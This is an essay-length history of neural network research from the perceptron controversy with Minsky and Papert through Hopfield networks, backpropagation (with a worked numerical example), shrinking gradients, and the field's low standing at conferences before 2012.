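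Rosenblatt's critics resented his publicity. One of them, whom the historian Pamela McCorduck did not name, called him "a press agent's dream" and said that his work did not support his claims. But symbolic researchers made claims at least as bold. Herbert Simon wrote in 1960 that machines would be technically able to take over all human functions in organisations in "much less than 25 years". In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Minsky as predicting a machine with average human intelligence within three to eight years. Minsky denied saying this. Rosen thought the article contained a lot of rubbish but admitted it had brought SRI useful notoriety. Exaggeration damaged Rosenblatt's standing with his rivals, but it can't be the main reason funders chose one approach over the other, because both sides exaggerated.

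Minsky and Rosenblatt were also personal rivals. Both had gone to the Bronx High School of Science, and their arguments at conferences in the late 1950s and early 1960s became well known. Minsky had worked on neural networks himself before giving them up, and Rosen suspected that he was upset to see someone else become famous in a field where he had not succeeded. Rosen was on the other side of the dispute and was guessing, but Minsky and Papert were fairly open about wanting to stop perceptron research.

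Minsky told Olazaran that by 1965 neural network researchers were asking for money to build bigger machines although they "didn't seem to be going anywhere". He said that he and Papert tried at that time to work out what such machines could do. In *Perceptrons*, they wrote of a "therapeutic compulsion" to dispel what they saw as a mystique around machines that store information throughout a network. Papert (1988), in an essay quoted in the thesis, admitted "some hostility in the energy behind the research" and said that part of their drive came from seeing money and effort wasted on misleading attempts at practical applications.

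These motives do not affect the theorems, which anyone could check. They are more relevant to the guess that adding layers would be "sterile", which rested on the judgement of people who wanted the money to go elsewhere. That judgement also had a good deal of support at the time. Minsky and Papert wrote that perceptrons did well on very simple problems but deteriorated quickly on harder ones, and the researchers in California had found much the same.

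Minsky's arguments had circulated for years before 1969, through his debates with Rosenblatt and his 1961 survey of AI. The early researchers Olazaran interviewed confirmed that many of these arguments had affected the field by the mid-1960s. So Minsky and Papert may bear some responsibility for the decline, even though their book was not published until 1969. But when Widrow and Nilsson explained why they had stopped, they mainly described what they had been unable to do themselves.

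Minsky gave inconsistent accounts of the book's effect. In 1981 he told the writer Jeremy Bernstein that there had been several thousand papers on perceptrons and that "our book put a stop to those". In 1989 he cited SRI's change of direction in the mid-1960s as a good example of the crisis in neural networks, and said that the perceptron project was by then "really dead". The second account fits the dates better. The book probably mattered more in the 1970s, when it gave people who had never worked on neural networks a reason not to start.

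### Olazaran's explanation and its weak point

In *A Sociological Study of the Official History of the Perceptrons Controversy*, Olazaran (1996) calls the standard interpretation of the debate, that Minsky and Papert had shown that researchers had to abandon neural networks, the "official history". Olazaran argues that this interpretation resulted from the rise of symbolic AI and its need for legitimacy. The researchers involved had agreed much less about what the theorems meant than the official history suggests, as Block's reply shows.

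In an influential 1976 paper, Newell and Simon counted the "absence of specific competing hypotheses" as evidence that intelligence consists of manipulating symbols. But there were few competing hypotheses partly because neural network research had lost its funding and most of its researchers, so their absence was weak evidence that the funders had chosen correctly.

The explanation is less convincing about why the controversy ended as it did. Olazaran follows a tradition in the sociology of science that holds that evidence can always be interpreted in more than one way, so evidence alone never ends a dispute. In this view, one side wins by gathering more allies, money and machines, and people then come to regard its position as technically superior. Superiority is a result of the settlement, "and therefore it cannot be the cause". Olazaran says there can be only one reason Rosenblatt did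 not answer Minsky and Papert effectively, which is that he was not powerful enough.

This rule usefully keeps historians from assuming that the losing side must have had the worse arguments, an assumption that would have looked reasonable in 1975 and foolish in 2015. But it also excludes technical merit as an explanation before anyone examines the evidence, so the study can't show that merit made little difference.

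The rule also treats disputed and agreed technical claims alike. Researchers disputed whether neural networks were an inferior approach to AI, and people may have accepted that they were largely because symbolic AI had won. But both sides agreed that nobody in 1965 had a reliable general method for training more than one layer. Rosenblatt acknowledged the lack of such a method in 1962 and Nilsson did in 1965, while both were still working on neural networks and the dispute was unresolved. Widrow was more hopeful in 1962, but later admitted that his group never found one.

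The alternative explanation is that researchers left because their machines had stopped improving. The interviews with Widrow, Rosen and Nilsson support this quite directly, although all three were explaining their own decisions and had reason to make them sound sensible. The lack of progress explains less well why so few people replaced those who left. Symbolic AI also had serious failures. For example, the techniques that Newell and Simon had used to prove logic theorems gave disappointing results when they extended them to other kinds of problem. Yet symbolic researchers kept enough money, computers and students to change methods and try again.

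The most plausible account combines the two explanations. Experienced groups gave up on multilayer networks because of technical failure, while money and computers help explain why they moved to symbolic AI or engineering and why few newcomers took up the problem. The field also had only a handful of major groups, so the loss of two of them and the death of Rosenblatt were enough to leave American research without a centre. The citation counts by Cardon and colleagues fit a gradual decline, since symbolic work was gaining ground from the early 1960s.

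### The 1970s

In some versions of the popular story, *Perceptrons* also caused an "AI winter", which the online journal Triple Ampersand (2020) describes as a supposed absence of AI research for a decade and a half. Haigh disputes that there was any general winter in the 1970s. He counted the members of SIGART, the AI group within the main American computing society, and found 1,241 in 1973, about twice as many as in 1969, and 3,500 by mid-1978. The society as a whole grew by less than half between 1969 and 1978.

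Society membership is a rough measure, since it reflects interest rather than research money or results. Haigh accepts that the leading laboratories may have suffered when Congress barred ARPA in 1973 from funding research without direct military relevance. Britain also cut its support for AI after a critical report that year by the mathematician James Lighthill. But the membership figures make it hard to attribute the neglect of neural networks in the 1970s to a general loss of interest in AI. The field was growing, and its new members were mostly learning symbolic methods.

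Lighthill's report was fairly favourable to the research closest to neural networks. According to Communications of the ACM, he endorsed both industrial automation and the computer modelling of brain functions, but objected to attempts to combine them into a science of machine intelligence. Most of those who continued with neural networks in the 1970s worked on modelling the brain. They published as neuroscientists, psychologists or mathematicians, and had little contact with the main AI laboratories.

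Olazaran's list of researchers who kept working on neural networks includes Christoph von der Malsburg, David Willshaw, Teuvo Kohonen, Igor Aleksander and Geoffrey Hinton in Europe, and Kunihiko Fukushima and Shun-ichi Amari in Japan. Von der Malsburg and Willshaw studied how connections between two sheets of nerve cells could arrange themselves into an orderly map. Kohonen, Willshaw and the American James Anderson worked on associative memories, which can retrieve a stored item from part of its content. Michael Arbib, Jack Cowan, Leon Cooper and Stephen Grossberg were also among those who continued in the United States. Grossberg taught at MIT from 1967 to 1975, and later accused Minsky and Papert of "intellectual indifference and political hostility" towards his discoveries there.

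David Marr published neural network models of the brain between 1969 and 1971, but then moved away from them because he decided that explanations in terms of neurons missed something important. He began working out what information a visual system has to extract from an image, and his approach became influential in symbolic AI. Researchers who stayed with neural networks often knew little of each other's work. Anderson recalled that people were doing similar things without communicating, and David Rumelhart, who took up neural networks later, said that they had worked "pretty much in isolation".

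## How did neural networks return in the 1980s, and why did progress stall?

In 1979 Geoffrey Hinton and James Anderson organised a small conference in La Jolla, California, to bring the scattered neural network researchers together. Two years later the Parallel Distributed Processing (PDP) group formed nearby, at the University of California, San Diego. Some members, like Hinton, had never left neural networks, while others were psychologists dissatisfied with symbolic models of memory and common sense. David Rumelhart was one of the psychologists who switched to neural networks. Around 1970 he had taught courses on both *Perceptrons* and a collection of symbolic AI papers edited by Minsky, and had taken the symbolic approach in his own research.

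The computer scientist Jerome Feldman, who attended yearly meetings with members of the group, later called them a "revolutionary cell". *Between the Booms*, in Communications of the ACM, notes that the revival took place largely outside the elite AI community at MIT, Stanford and Carnegie Mellon. AI textbooks of the 1980s had stopped mentioning neural networks.

### Hopfield's network and the Boltzmann machine

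John Hopfield was a physicist at the California Institute of Technology (Caltech) who had moved into molecular biology. In the network he described in 1982, every unit is connected to every other, with the same weight in both directions. He took the mathematics from a model of magnetic materials, in which each atom tends to line up with the field of its neighbours. Any state of the network has an "energy",

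E = −½ Σ wᵢⱼ oᵢ oⱼ + Σ θᵢ oᵢ,

where oᵢ is 1 if unit i is on and 0 if it is off, wᵢⱼ is the weight between units i and j, and θᵢ is the unit's threshold. Units update one at a time, turning on if their weighted total reaches the threshold and off if it doesn't. If the total exceeds the threshold by 3, turning on lowers the energy by 3. No update can raise the energy, so the network eventually settles in a low point, like a ball in a valley. To store a pattern, one chooses weights that put a low point there, and a damaged copy of the pattern will usually roll down to it. The capacity is small, at about 15 patterns for 100 units, and the network sometimes settles in a low point that matches none of them.

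Associative memories of this general kind already existed, and in 1981 Robert Hummel and Steven Zucker had circulated a report pointing out that networks with symmetric connections have an energy function. Hopfield's paper had far more influence. In a 1990 textbook, Robert Hecht-Nielsen estimated that Hopfield and his early converts had directly recruited about a third of the people working on neural networks by the beginning of 1986. Hopfield thought physicists read his paper partly because he had done solid physics before, but he found it hard to separate this from the appeal of a network they could analyse mathematically.

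Hinton and Terrence Sejnowski heard Hopfield speak at a small meeting in Rochester in about 1982 and developed his network into the Boltzmann machine. They added hidden units and made the units respond partly at random, so the network could escape a shallow valley and find a deeper one. Training has two phases. In the first, the experimenter holds the input and output units at their correct values and strengthens the connection between any two units that are on together. In the second, the experimenter holds only the inputs and weakens the connections between units that are on together. The two phases cancel out once the network produces the right outputs by itself. Hinton, Sejnowski and David Ackley presented this in 1985 as a solution to the problem Rosenblatt had failed to solve, though the procedure was very slow.

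### Backpropagation

A faster method followed within a year. Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1986), in *Learning representations by back-propagating errors*, trained multilayer networks by working out how a small change in each weight would affect the error at the output. Consider a network with one input, two hidden units called A and B, and one output unit. The input is 1 and the output should also be 1. The weights from the input are 1 to A and −1 to B, and the weights to the output unit are 1 from A and −1 from B. (Thresholds are left out here, but the same method trains them.)

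The forward pass computes the output. Each unit adds up its weighted inputs to get a total z, then applies the sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), instead of a hard threshold. The sigmoid is an S-shaped curve that rises smoothly from 0 to 1. A's total is 1, which gives an output of 0.731, and B's total is −1, which gives 0.269. The output unit's total is 0.731 − 0.269 = 0.462, which gives an output of 0.614. The error is half the squared difference from the target, or ½ × 0.386² = 0.075.

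The backward pass assigns each unit an error signal. For the output unit, this is the difference between the target and its response, multiplied by the slope of the sigmoid at that response. The slope at a response o is o(1 − o), which is 0.237 here, so the signal is 0.386 × 0.237 = 0.092. A hidden unit affects the error only through the units it feeds, so its signal is the output unit's signal multiplied by the connecting weight and by the hidden unit's own slope. For A this gives 0.092 × 1 × 0.197 = 0.018, and for B, whose outgoing weight is negative, −0.018. With several output units, a hidden unit's signal is the sum of the contributions from each. This calculation uses the chain rule of calculus, which says that the effect of one quantity on another is the product of the effects at each step between them.

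Each weight then changes by the error signal of the unit it leads to, times the value it carries, times a learning rate, which is 1 here.

| Connection | Old weight | Change | New weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| A to output | 1 | 0.092 × 0.731 = 0.067 | 1.067 |
| B to output | −1 | 0.092 × 0.269 = 0.025 | −0.975 |
| Input to A | 1 | 0.018 × 1 = 0.018 | 1.018 |
| Input to B | −1 | −0.018 × 1 = −0.018 | −1.018 |

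With the new weights, the output is 0.628, slightly closer to 1. B had been lowering the output, and the update reduces both B's response and its effect on the output. Training repeats this cycle many times over all the examples. During training, hidden units "come to represent important features of the task domain", according to the abstract of *Learning representations by back-propagating errors*.

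The backward pass takes about as much computation as the forward pass, however many weights there are. The more obvious method of nudging one weight at a time and measuring the change in error would take 10,000 forward passes for a single update of a network with 10,000 weights.

Rosenblatt's hard threshold would make the calculation useless. Its slope is zero everywhere except at the jump, where it has none, so every error signal would be zero or undefined and would not show which way to change the weights. Removing the threshold, as Widrow's LMS algorithm in effect did during training, works for one layer, but several layers of units that only add up their weighted inputs can compute nothing that a single layer cannot. The sigmoid avoids both problems because it is curved and has a slope everywhere. Widrow later wrote that the idea had never occurred to researchers in the 1960s, largely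 because they worked almost entirely with hard thresholds.

### Why earlier versions went unnoticed

Most of the ideas were much older. Rosenblatt's 1962 book has a chapter on a "back-propagating error correction procedure", which passed corrections back from the response units, but he had no quantitative theory of how such a network would perform. Engineers were using similar backward calculations in control theory by the 1960s. In 1970 Seppo Linnainmaa, a master's student in Helsinki, described how to calculate all the derivatives of a long computation by working backwards through it. He wanted to track how rounding errors build up, and did not apply the method to neural networks.

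Paul Werbos wanted to apply backpropagation to neural networks. As a doctoral student at Harvard, he went to see Minsky in 1970 or 1971 with a proposal for neurons with smooth responses, which he said would overcome the conclusions of *Perceptrons*. By his account, Minsky told him it was not promising. Werbos then wrote a short paper on training a multilayer perceptron, and a Harvard scientist told him the method would work but was not important enough for a doctorate. His 1974 thesis used the method to forecast nationalism instead. In the early 1980s he asked Charles Smith, a mathematician at MIT, to support work on neural networks. Smith thought the idea was workable but that Werbos, by then a civil servant, was the wrong person to pursue it. Smith later moved to a foundation that helped fund the PDP group.

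Werbos has a stake in this story, but Minsky confirmed part of it. In an interview, Minsky brought up someone who had thought of backpropagation, and agreed that it was Werbos. He said the idea was "not a good discovery" because it typically needed 100,000 repetitions and such methods usually got stuck. So within about two years of calling the training of multilayer networks an important research problem, Minsky had seen a proposed solution and rejected it. His technical objections were reasonable guesses in 1971, but apparently nobody tested them.

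Werbos believes his idea reached the PDP group by word of mouth. Rumelhart firmly denied this and said he had not heard of Werbos until well after publishing. The 1986 paper has only four references, none of them to Werbos or Linnainmaa. It does cite a 1985 paper by Yann LeCun, who had found a similar method in France. David Parker had found another in the United States at about the same time. Three independent discoveries within a few years suggest that the idea was not especially hard to find once people were looking for it.

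Papert doubted that discovering backpropagation earlier would have helped. He told an interviewer that the science had been around for years but nobody was paying attention, and that anyone who wanted to work on backpropagation in the 1960s or 1970s would not have got much funding. He also said that the PDP group's experiments were so small that people could have run them in the 1960s. He meant this as a criticism of the experiments, but if he was right, researchers could have tested Minsky's objection at least 15 years earlier than they did.

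A rough calculation supports Papert about the smallest examples. The PDP group's network for computing the parity of four inputs has 25 adjustable numbers, and training it took 45,200 presentations of a pattern, or around seven million arithmetic operations. A computer performing 100,000 operations a second would finish in about a minute. Papert's claim is less true of the applications that later impressed people. A commenter on *The Perceptron Controversy* estimated that TD-Gammon, a neural network of the early 1990s that learned backgammon, took about 2 × 10¹³ operations to train, and that $10,000 of hardware could have done this in about a day in 1970. But this estimate assumes that a dollar bought a million operations per second. The CDC 7600, one of the fastest computers of the time, cost about $5 million and performed roughly ten million operations a second, so the training would have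 taken more than three weeks. Researchers in 1970 could therefore have shown that backpropagation trained hidden units, but they would have struggled to show that it was useful.

### The PDP volumes, NIPS and DARPA

The two PDP volumes of 1986 presented neural networks as an alternative to symbolic AI and introduced most newcomers to the subject. Minsky and Papert called them the "connectionist manifesto". In a 1988 essay available on The Daily Papert, Papert recalled that he had known research was growing but would not have believed that connectionism was about to become the central topic wherever people discussed AI.

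Attendance at meetings gives some idea of the growth. Fesenmaier's *How Caltech Launched a Leading AI Conference* traces the conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NIPS, now NeurIPS) to a 1982 workshop on Hopfield's model with 75 participants. A meeting in Santa Barbara in 1986 had about 150, and the first official conference, in Denver in November 1987, had around 600, including biologists, mathematicians and engineers. According to Communications of the ACM, combined attendance at the general AI conferences was meanwhile falling from its 1986 peak. Neural networks were therefore gaining ground as symbolic AI lost the money and prestige that expert systems had brought it.

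In 1986 a team led by Rumelhart and James McClelland sent DARPA, as ARPA was by then called, a report arguing that the field had been seriously underfunded for at least a decade. DARPA then commissioned a study, which MIT's Lincoln Laboratory ran from October 1987 to February 1988. The published study included criticism of one of the best-known demonstrations of the time, in which Hopfield and a colleague had used a network to look for the shortest route through a list of cities. DARPA's involvement came after Hopfield's network, the Boltzmann machine and backpropagation, so it may explain some of the field's later growth but not the development of those methods.

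### The 1988 edition of *Perceptrons*

In the PDP volumes' chapter on backpropagation, Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams acknowledged that the method can get stuck in a local minimum, where every small change to the weights increases the error even though better weights exist elsewhere. But they reported that in practice it led to solutions "in virtually every case", and concluded that the pessimism about multilayer machines in Minsky and Papert's book had been misplaced.

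Minsky and Papert replied in 1988 with a new edition. *reading perceptron book* notes that it reprints the text of a 1972 printing and adds only a prologue and an epilogue. They argued that backpropagation was merely an efficient way to do hill-climbing, the familiar technique of making small improvements. In their experience, hill-climbing worked on easy problems but became impractical on large ones. Unlike the perceptron rule, backpropagation was not guaranteed to find a solution. They also objected that the successful examples were tiny. The parity network was trained on each of the 16 possible inputs 2,825 times before it got them all right, and they asked whether this was "a good result or a bad result".

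They were right to worry about parity. In 1988, Gerald Tesauro and Bob Janssens measured how long backpropagation took to learn parity with two to eight inputs, and found that each additional input multiplied the training time by about four. At that rate, 20 inputs would take about 17 million times as long as eight. Avrim Blum and Ronald Rivest showed in the same year that there is probably no fast training method that always works. Even for a network with two hidden threshold units, deciding whether any weights fit a given set of examples is NP-complete, so every known method can take exponentially long in the worst case.

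But real tasks turned out to be much easier than parity. LeCun's 1989 network for reading handwritten zip codes had 256 inputs, one for each pixel. Training took 23 passes through 7,291 examples, or about 168,000 presentations, less than four times as many as the PDP group had needed for parity with four inputs. The number of inputs was therefore a poor guide to difficulty. Digits contain strokes and corners that a network can learn to detect separately, and LeCun's network was built to take advantage of this. In parity, no part of the input gives any clue to the answer by itself.

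Minsky and Papert also claimed that multilayer networks would be no better than perceptrons at recognising connected figures. They were wrong about what is possible. A network can first mark every pair of neighbouring black points as joined, then every pair joined by a path of up to two steps, then four, and so on. On a grid of 100 by 100 points, 14 doublings are enough to cover the longest path. Done in the obvious way, each doubling takes about 500 billion units, because it needs one for every possible midpoint of every pair. That is far too many to be practical, but the number grows with the cube of the number of points, not exponentially, and the network doesn't need enormous weights.

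So backpropagation had not removed the problem of scale for every task, and in 1988 nobody knew which tasks still had that problem. Minsky and Papert's best point was that researchers should identify those tasks instead of making general claims about hill-climbing. They wrongly assumed, as they had in 1969, that the hard cases were typical. This time their criticism had little effect on the field, because researchers could run backpropagation and see it work.

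### Shrinking gradients

A more lasting obstacle came from within the field and appears in the worked example, where the error signal was 0.092 at the output unit but only 0.018, about a fifth as large, at the hidden units. Each further layer multiplies the signal by another weight and another slope. The slope of the sigmoid, o(1 − o), is at most 0.25, which it reaches when the response is 0.5. With weights of size one and a single path through the network, the signal that reaches a unit ten layers back is at most 0.25¹⁰, or about one millionth, of the original. As a result, the layers near the input hardly change while those near the output learn.

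Larger weights do not reliably solve this. A weight of 4 would exactly offset a slope of 0.25, but large weights tend to produce large totals, where the sigmoid is nearly flat. At a total of 4, its slope is about 0.018, and multiplying by 4 gives only 0.07. If the products of weight and slope are consistently greater than one, the signal grows from layer to layer until training becomes unstable.

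Sepp Hochreiter analysed this problem in his 1991 diploma thesis at the Technical University of Munich. The thesis was in German and had few readers abroad. He was studying recurrent networks, whose connections form loops that let them process sequences such as speech. Training such a network by backpropagation means treating each time step as another layer. A network that has to connect a word with something said 100 steps earlier is therefore in effect 100 layers deep, even if it has only a few units.

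Yoshua Bengio, Patrice Simard and Paolo Frasconi reached a wider audience in 1994 with *Learning Long-Term Dependencies with Gradient Descent Is Difficult*. They trained small recurrent networks to report, at the end of a sequence, which of two kinds of input had come at the beginning. Training succeeded less often as the sequences got longer. They also proved that a network of the kind they studied could store information robustly or learn easily what to store, but not both. To remember something reliably despite noise, the network must pull its state back towards the stored value after every disturbance. This pull also cancels the effect of small changes made earlier, so the gradient with respect to earlier steps shrinks exponentially.

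This was stronger evidence than Minsky and Papert's intuition, because it included a proof and an experiment, and because Bengio was one of the people most committed to neural networks. But it supported a narrower conclusion than the general pessimism about deep networks that followed. The proof was about recurrent networks, which use the same weights at every step, and it applies only loosely to ordinary networks, which have different weights in every layer. The figure of one millionth depends on sigmoid units and the size of the weights, two design choices that later researchers changed.

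In the early 1990s, however, researchers had little reason to train deeper networks. The DARPA study had reported that two hidden layers were enough to separate any groups of inputs, and in 1989 George Cybenko proved that a network with one hidden layer can approximate any continuous function as closely as desired. These results did not establish how many units such networks need, which can be far more than in a deeper network. But they made additional layers look unnecessary as well as hard to train, and most researchers continued to use one or two hidden layers.

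## How marginal was neural network research from the mid-1990s to 2011?

From about 1995 to 2011, neural networks had little standing at the main conferences on machine learning and computer vision, although engineers elsewhere kept using them. In the early 2000s, banks used LeCun's character recognition technology to read 10 to 20% of all cheques in the United States. But Bengio has recalled that students were reluctant to work on neural networks because they feared that conferences would reject their papers. *Interesting Neural Network Papers at ICML 2011* (2011), a post by a neural network researcher on the machine learning blog hunch.net, noted that people were using the "once disreputable" word "neural" again.

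Most of the evidence for this low standing comes from the recollections of people who were involved, most of whom turned out to be right about neural networks. Interviewers have had less reason to seek out researchers who gave up after a few rejections, or who defended some other unfashionable method that never succeeded. The recollections therefore probably make the resistance look more uniform and less reasonable than it was.

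### Recollections of rejection

Cardon and colleagues interviewed three anonymous French computer scientists involved in the revival of neural networks. One of them, a computer vision researcher, told them in 2018 that until about 2010, people who said they were working on a neural network could not publish a paper. When LeCun was a guest professor at this researcher's laboratory, "We had to make the effort of eating with him", the researcher said, and nobody wanted to go. CVPR, the leading computer vision conference, was rejecting LeCun's papers, and most people had moved to the more fashionable SVMs.

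The speaker seems to have been one of those who avoided LeCun, so the story is at least not self-serving. In this account, LeCun's hosts also had a reason for their low opinion. When he said he had a ten-layer network, they asked what was new, since it worked no better than the last one, and he would answer that there was not enough data. The same researcher said that only five laboratories in the world knew how to train such networks, and that "we couldn't manage to train them". People who had tried and failed to train the networks had reason to distrust them, even if a few experts were getting better results.

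Some of this is exaggerated. The same researcher described the graduate student who presented the winning ImageNet entry in 2012 as about 17 years old, and said that Hinton had locked him in a room until the network worked. Researchers could also publish work on neural networks. In 2006, NIPS accepted a paper by Bengio's group on training deep networks. That year LeCun was a programme chair of CVPR, so he helped run paper selection at the conference that was rejecting his own work. His colleagues evidently respected him as a scientist but doubted his method.

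Another interviewee, a pioneer of deep learning in France, recalled that for years reviewers raised a single objection, that neural networks were not "convex", meaning that training might not find the best weights. The researcher added, "But we didn't give a damn".

Early in 2012, LeCun wrote to the organisers of CVPR to withdraw a paper on labelling every part of a scene, such as road, sky and buildings, because the reviews were so poor. In the letter, which later circulated online, he said that the paper's system had beaten all published results on three standard datasets. He said the reviewers had even criticised the system for learning which features of an image to use, when most systems relied on features that experts had designed. The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) accepted the paper later that year. The letter is better evidence than the story about meals, because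 LeCun wrote it months before the ImageNet contest, but it gives only his side.

Rejection by itself proves little, because these conferences rejected most submissions. According to Paper Copilot's *NIPS 2003 Venue Overview*, NIPS accepted 198 of 717 submissions that year, or 28%. If each paper had an independent 28% chance, an author who submitted five had about one chance in five of having them all rejected. Even in 2021, when neural networks dominated NeurIPS and LeCun had won a Turing Award, the conference rejected one of his papers, as Analytics India Magazine's *Yann LeCun Paper Rejected* reported. Its reviewers did not know who had written the papers.

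Researchers who used other methods also felt mistreated, and their complaints could resemble those of neural network researchers. In an older post on the same blog, one of the inventors of Searn, an algorithm for predicting structured outputs such as the grammar of a sentence, complained that ICML had conditionally accepted their paper and then rejected it. The inventor claimed that Searn had outperformed every other algorithm on all the problems they had tried and came with a theoretical guarantee, and called part of the committee's reasoning "simply false".

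The reviewers' reasons are therefore more informative than the number of rejections. A reviewer who marks down a paper for weak results may be holding neural networks to the same standard as other methods. Objecting that the method is not convex, or that the system learns its own features, rejects the whole approach, and better results would not answer the objection. The French interviews and LeCun's letter both describe such objections, but it is hard to say how common they were without the reviews themselves.

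### The remark about NIPS titles

In 2000, the organisers of NIPS pointed out that submissions with "neural networks" in the title were less likely to be accepted than others, according to Simard, Steinkraus and Platt (2003) in *Best Practices for Convolutional Neural Networks Applied to Visual Document Analysis*. Submissions were more likely to be accepted if their titles mentioned SVMs, Bayesian networks or variational methods, which were newer approaches with a stronger basis in statistics or optimisation. This is the nearest thing to a documented bias against neural networks. NIPS had itself grown out of a workshop on Hopfield's neural network less than 20 years earlier.

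This 2003 account is stronger evidence than the later recollections because nobody knew then that neural networks would win. But it was not a neutral source. The abstract recommends neural networks for document analysis, and Patrice Simard had worked with Bengio on the 1994 paper about shrinking gradients. One of his two coauthors, John Platt, was best known for a fast algorithm for training SVMs, though, so he had no obvious reason to invent a grievance on behalf of neural networks.

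But Simard and colleagues were repeating what the organisers had said, and gave no figures. Even an exact acceptance rate would have several possible explanations. Suppose the conference accepted 15% of submissions with "neural networks" in the title and 30% of the rest. Reviewers may have been prejudiced against the words. The papers may also have been worse on average, for instance because newcomers applying a standard network to a new problem used the general term, while specialists named a particular technique.

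The correlation could also become stronger without any change in the reviewers' attitudes. If the better-informed neural network researchers reacted to reviewers by leaving the words out, the papers that still used them would be weaker on average. Something like this probably happened, since according to *Interesting Neural Network Papers at ICML 2011*, people had been using "deep learning" in place of the older name. If they were avoiding the older name, they presumably thought it did harm, so this explanation still implies a bad reputation.

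NIPS proceedings contain only accepted papers, so a fall in the yearly number of neural network papers could mean that reviewers had become hostile or that researchers had stopped submitting them. Distinguishing between these explanations would also require the titles of rejected papers.

Some of the people who made this change had once worked on neural networks themselves. Michael Jordan had the most papers of any author at NIPS in 2003, with eight by Paper Copilot's count. He had been Rumelhart's student in San Diego in the 1980s and designed an early recurrent network there, but by 2003 he was a leading figure in probabilistic methods. Researchers like him knew neural networks first-hand, unlike the symbolic researchers of the 1970s who had only read that *Perceptrons* had discredited them.

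### Publication counts

The citation data seem to contradict all this, since they show connectionist work overtaking symbolic work in the mid-1990s. Cardon and colleagues built two collections by searching Web of Science in February 2018. The connectionist collection contains 106,278 publications that use terms such as "artificial neural network", "perceptron", "Hopfield network" or "deep learning". The symbolic one contains 65,522 that use terms such as "expert system", "logic programming" and "theorem prover". The researchers then compared how many publications from each period the two collections cited.

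The sizes of the collections reveal little about the 1990s, because they include everything up to early 2018, after more than five years of rapid growth in deep learning. The graph also seems to place a cited work at the date it appeared, not the date someone cited it, since it starts in 1935, eight years before McCulloch and Pitts published their threshold unit. If so, it counts the 1997 article by Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber on long short-term memory (LSTM), a recurrent network designed to avoid shrinking gradients, towards 1997, although the article received most of its citations after 2012. Some of the apparent strength of neural networks in the late 1990s may therefore reflect interest that came 20 years later.

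More seriously, neither list of search terms includes SVMs, Bayesian networks or decision trees, the methods that competed with neural networks at machine learning conferences. The connectionist line could therefore have passed the declining symbolic one even if neural networks had lost ground to SVMs every year after 1995.

The leading conferences were also too small to affect the totals much. At its 2003 rate of 198 papers a year, NIPS would have published about 3,400 papers between 1995 and 2011, equivalent to about 3% of the connectionist collection. Even if neural networks had disappeared from NIPS entirely, the change would not have been visible on the graph.

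Most of the other papers came from a much wider range of fields. An engineer forecasting a river's level, for example, could train a small network on past measurements, check its predictions against later ones, and publish the result in a journal on water resources. The journal's reviewers would care about the forecast and probably had no view on convexity. Neural network specialists also had their own outlets, including a journal that the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers started in 1990 and the International Joint Conference on Neural Networks (IJCNN).

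The publication counts and the testimony cover different activities. Engineers routinely applied the networks of the 1980s, which had one or two hidden layers, but only a few laboratories tried to train much deeper ones, and they struggled to win acceptance for this work. The counts rule out the strongest version of the story, in which almost everyone had abandoned neural networks, but they provide little information about the work on deeper networks, which later mattered most.

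### What the surveys found

Several surveys between 2009 and 2013 covered how people interested in human-level AI expected it to come about. *How long until human-level AI?* (Baum, Goertzel and Goertzel, 2011) reports a survey of 21 participants at a March 2009 conference in Washington on artificial general intelligence (AGI), the attempt to build machines with broad, human-like abilities. The questionnaire listed seven specific approaches, including "formal neural networks", hand-coded knowledge and evolutionary learning, and the option of combining several. A majority preferred a combination.

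*How Long Till Human-Level AI?* (Goertzel, Baum and Goertzel, 2010) reports that no specific approach had strong support from more than a few respondents, and that probability theory did best. Neural networks were therefore a minority choice, as was every other approach. Seventeen of the 21 respondents did AI research, but AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey* points out that people who attend such a conference are probably much more optimistic than most about how soon human-level AI will arrive.

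In *Machine Intelligence Survey*, Sandberg and Bostrom (2011) report an informal poll from an Oxford conference in January 2011. They asked how similar the first human-level machine would be to the human brain, a question that bears only indirectly on neural networks. Of the 32 people who answered, 12 expected a design substantially inspired by biology, 12 a completely artificial one, and eight a close copy of the brain. With so few answers, this is statistically indistinguishable from an even split. A neural network could fit either of the first two descriptions, depending on how seriously the respondent took the comparison with nerve cells.

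Of these surveys, only Müller and Bostrom's *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016) gives a clear share for neural networks. Müller and Bostrom asked which research approaches might contribute most to a machine that could do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person. Respondents could choose any number of 17 options, and neural networks came fourth.

| Approach | Share of respondents |
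|---|---|
| Cognitive science | 47.9% |
| Designs that combine several mental functions in one system | 42.0% |
| Methods learned from computer models of the brain | 42.0% |
| Neural networks | 39.6% |
| Faster computers | 37.3% |
| Very large datasets | 35.5% |
| Systems based on logic | 21.3% |
| Bayesian networks | 2.6% |

This support is weaker than it looks, because the average respondent chose between four and five options. Choosing neural networks meant only that they were among the things that might help. Müller and Bostrom also sent out their questionnaires between November 2012 and May 2013, after Hinton's team had won the ImageNet contest in October 2012. Some respondents may have known about the result, though news of it had hardly spread beyond computer vision by then.

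The respondents were also not the people who had reviewed papers for NIPS. Of the 170, 72 had attended AGI conferences, 43 had attended a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI, and 26 belonged to the Greek AI association. Only 29 came from a list of the 100 most cited authors in AI. According to PT-AI, the philosophy conference's website, 107 of the 170 gave computer science as their main discipline. In PT-AI's *Questionnaire Experts Comments*, one respondent complained that the list should have had a box for machine learning instead of singling out neural networks. Müller and Bostrom called the options an "eclectic mix" and attached little significance to them.

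Bayesian networks were among the methods that had helped a paper's chances at NIPS in 2000, but they came last in this survey, with less than a tenth of the support for neural networks. The respondents, who thought about human-level AI, were far from the machine learning mainstream and were evidently asking different questions from its reviewers. The survey is reasonable evidence that not everyone interested in AI ridiculed neural networks, but it can't measure their reputation among machine learning researchers.

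### How the holdouts kept going

Cardon and colleagues write that the small group around Hinton, LeCun and Bengio received support only from the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research. The institute's programme on neural computation and perception, which Hinton directed, began in 2004. It brought together researchers from several universities and disciplines, so people who were isolated in their own departments had colleagues to argue with. This was valuable to a group whose work most reviewers disliked. The programme did not have to fund everything, because all three men had permanent university posts by then and could continue their work without losing their salaries.

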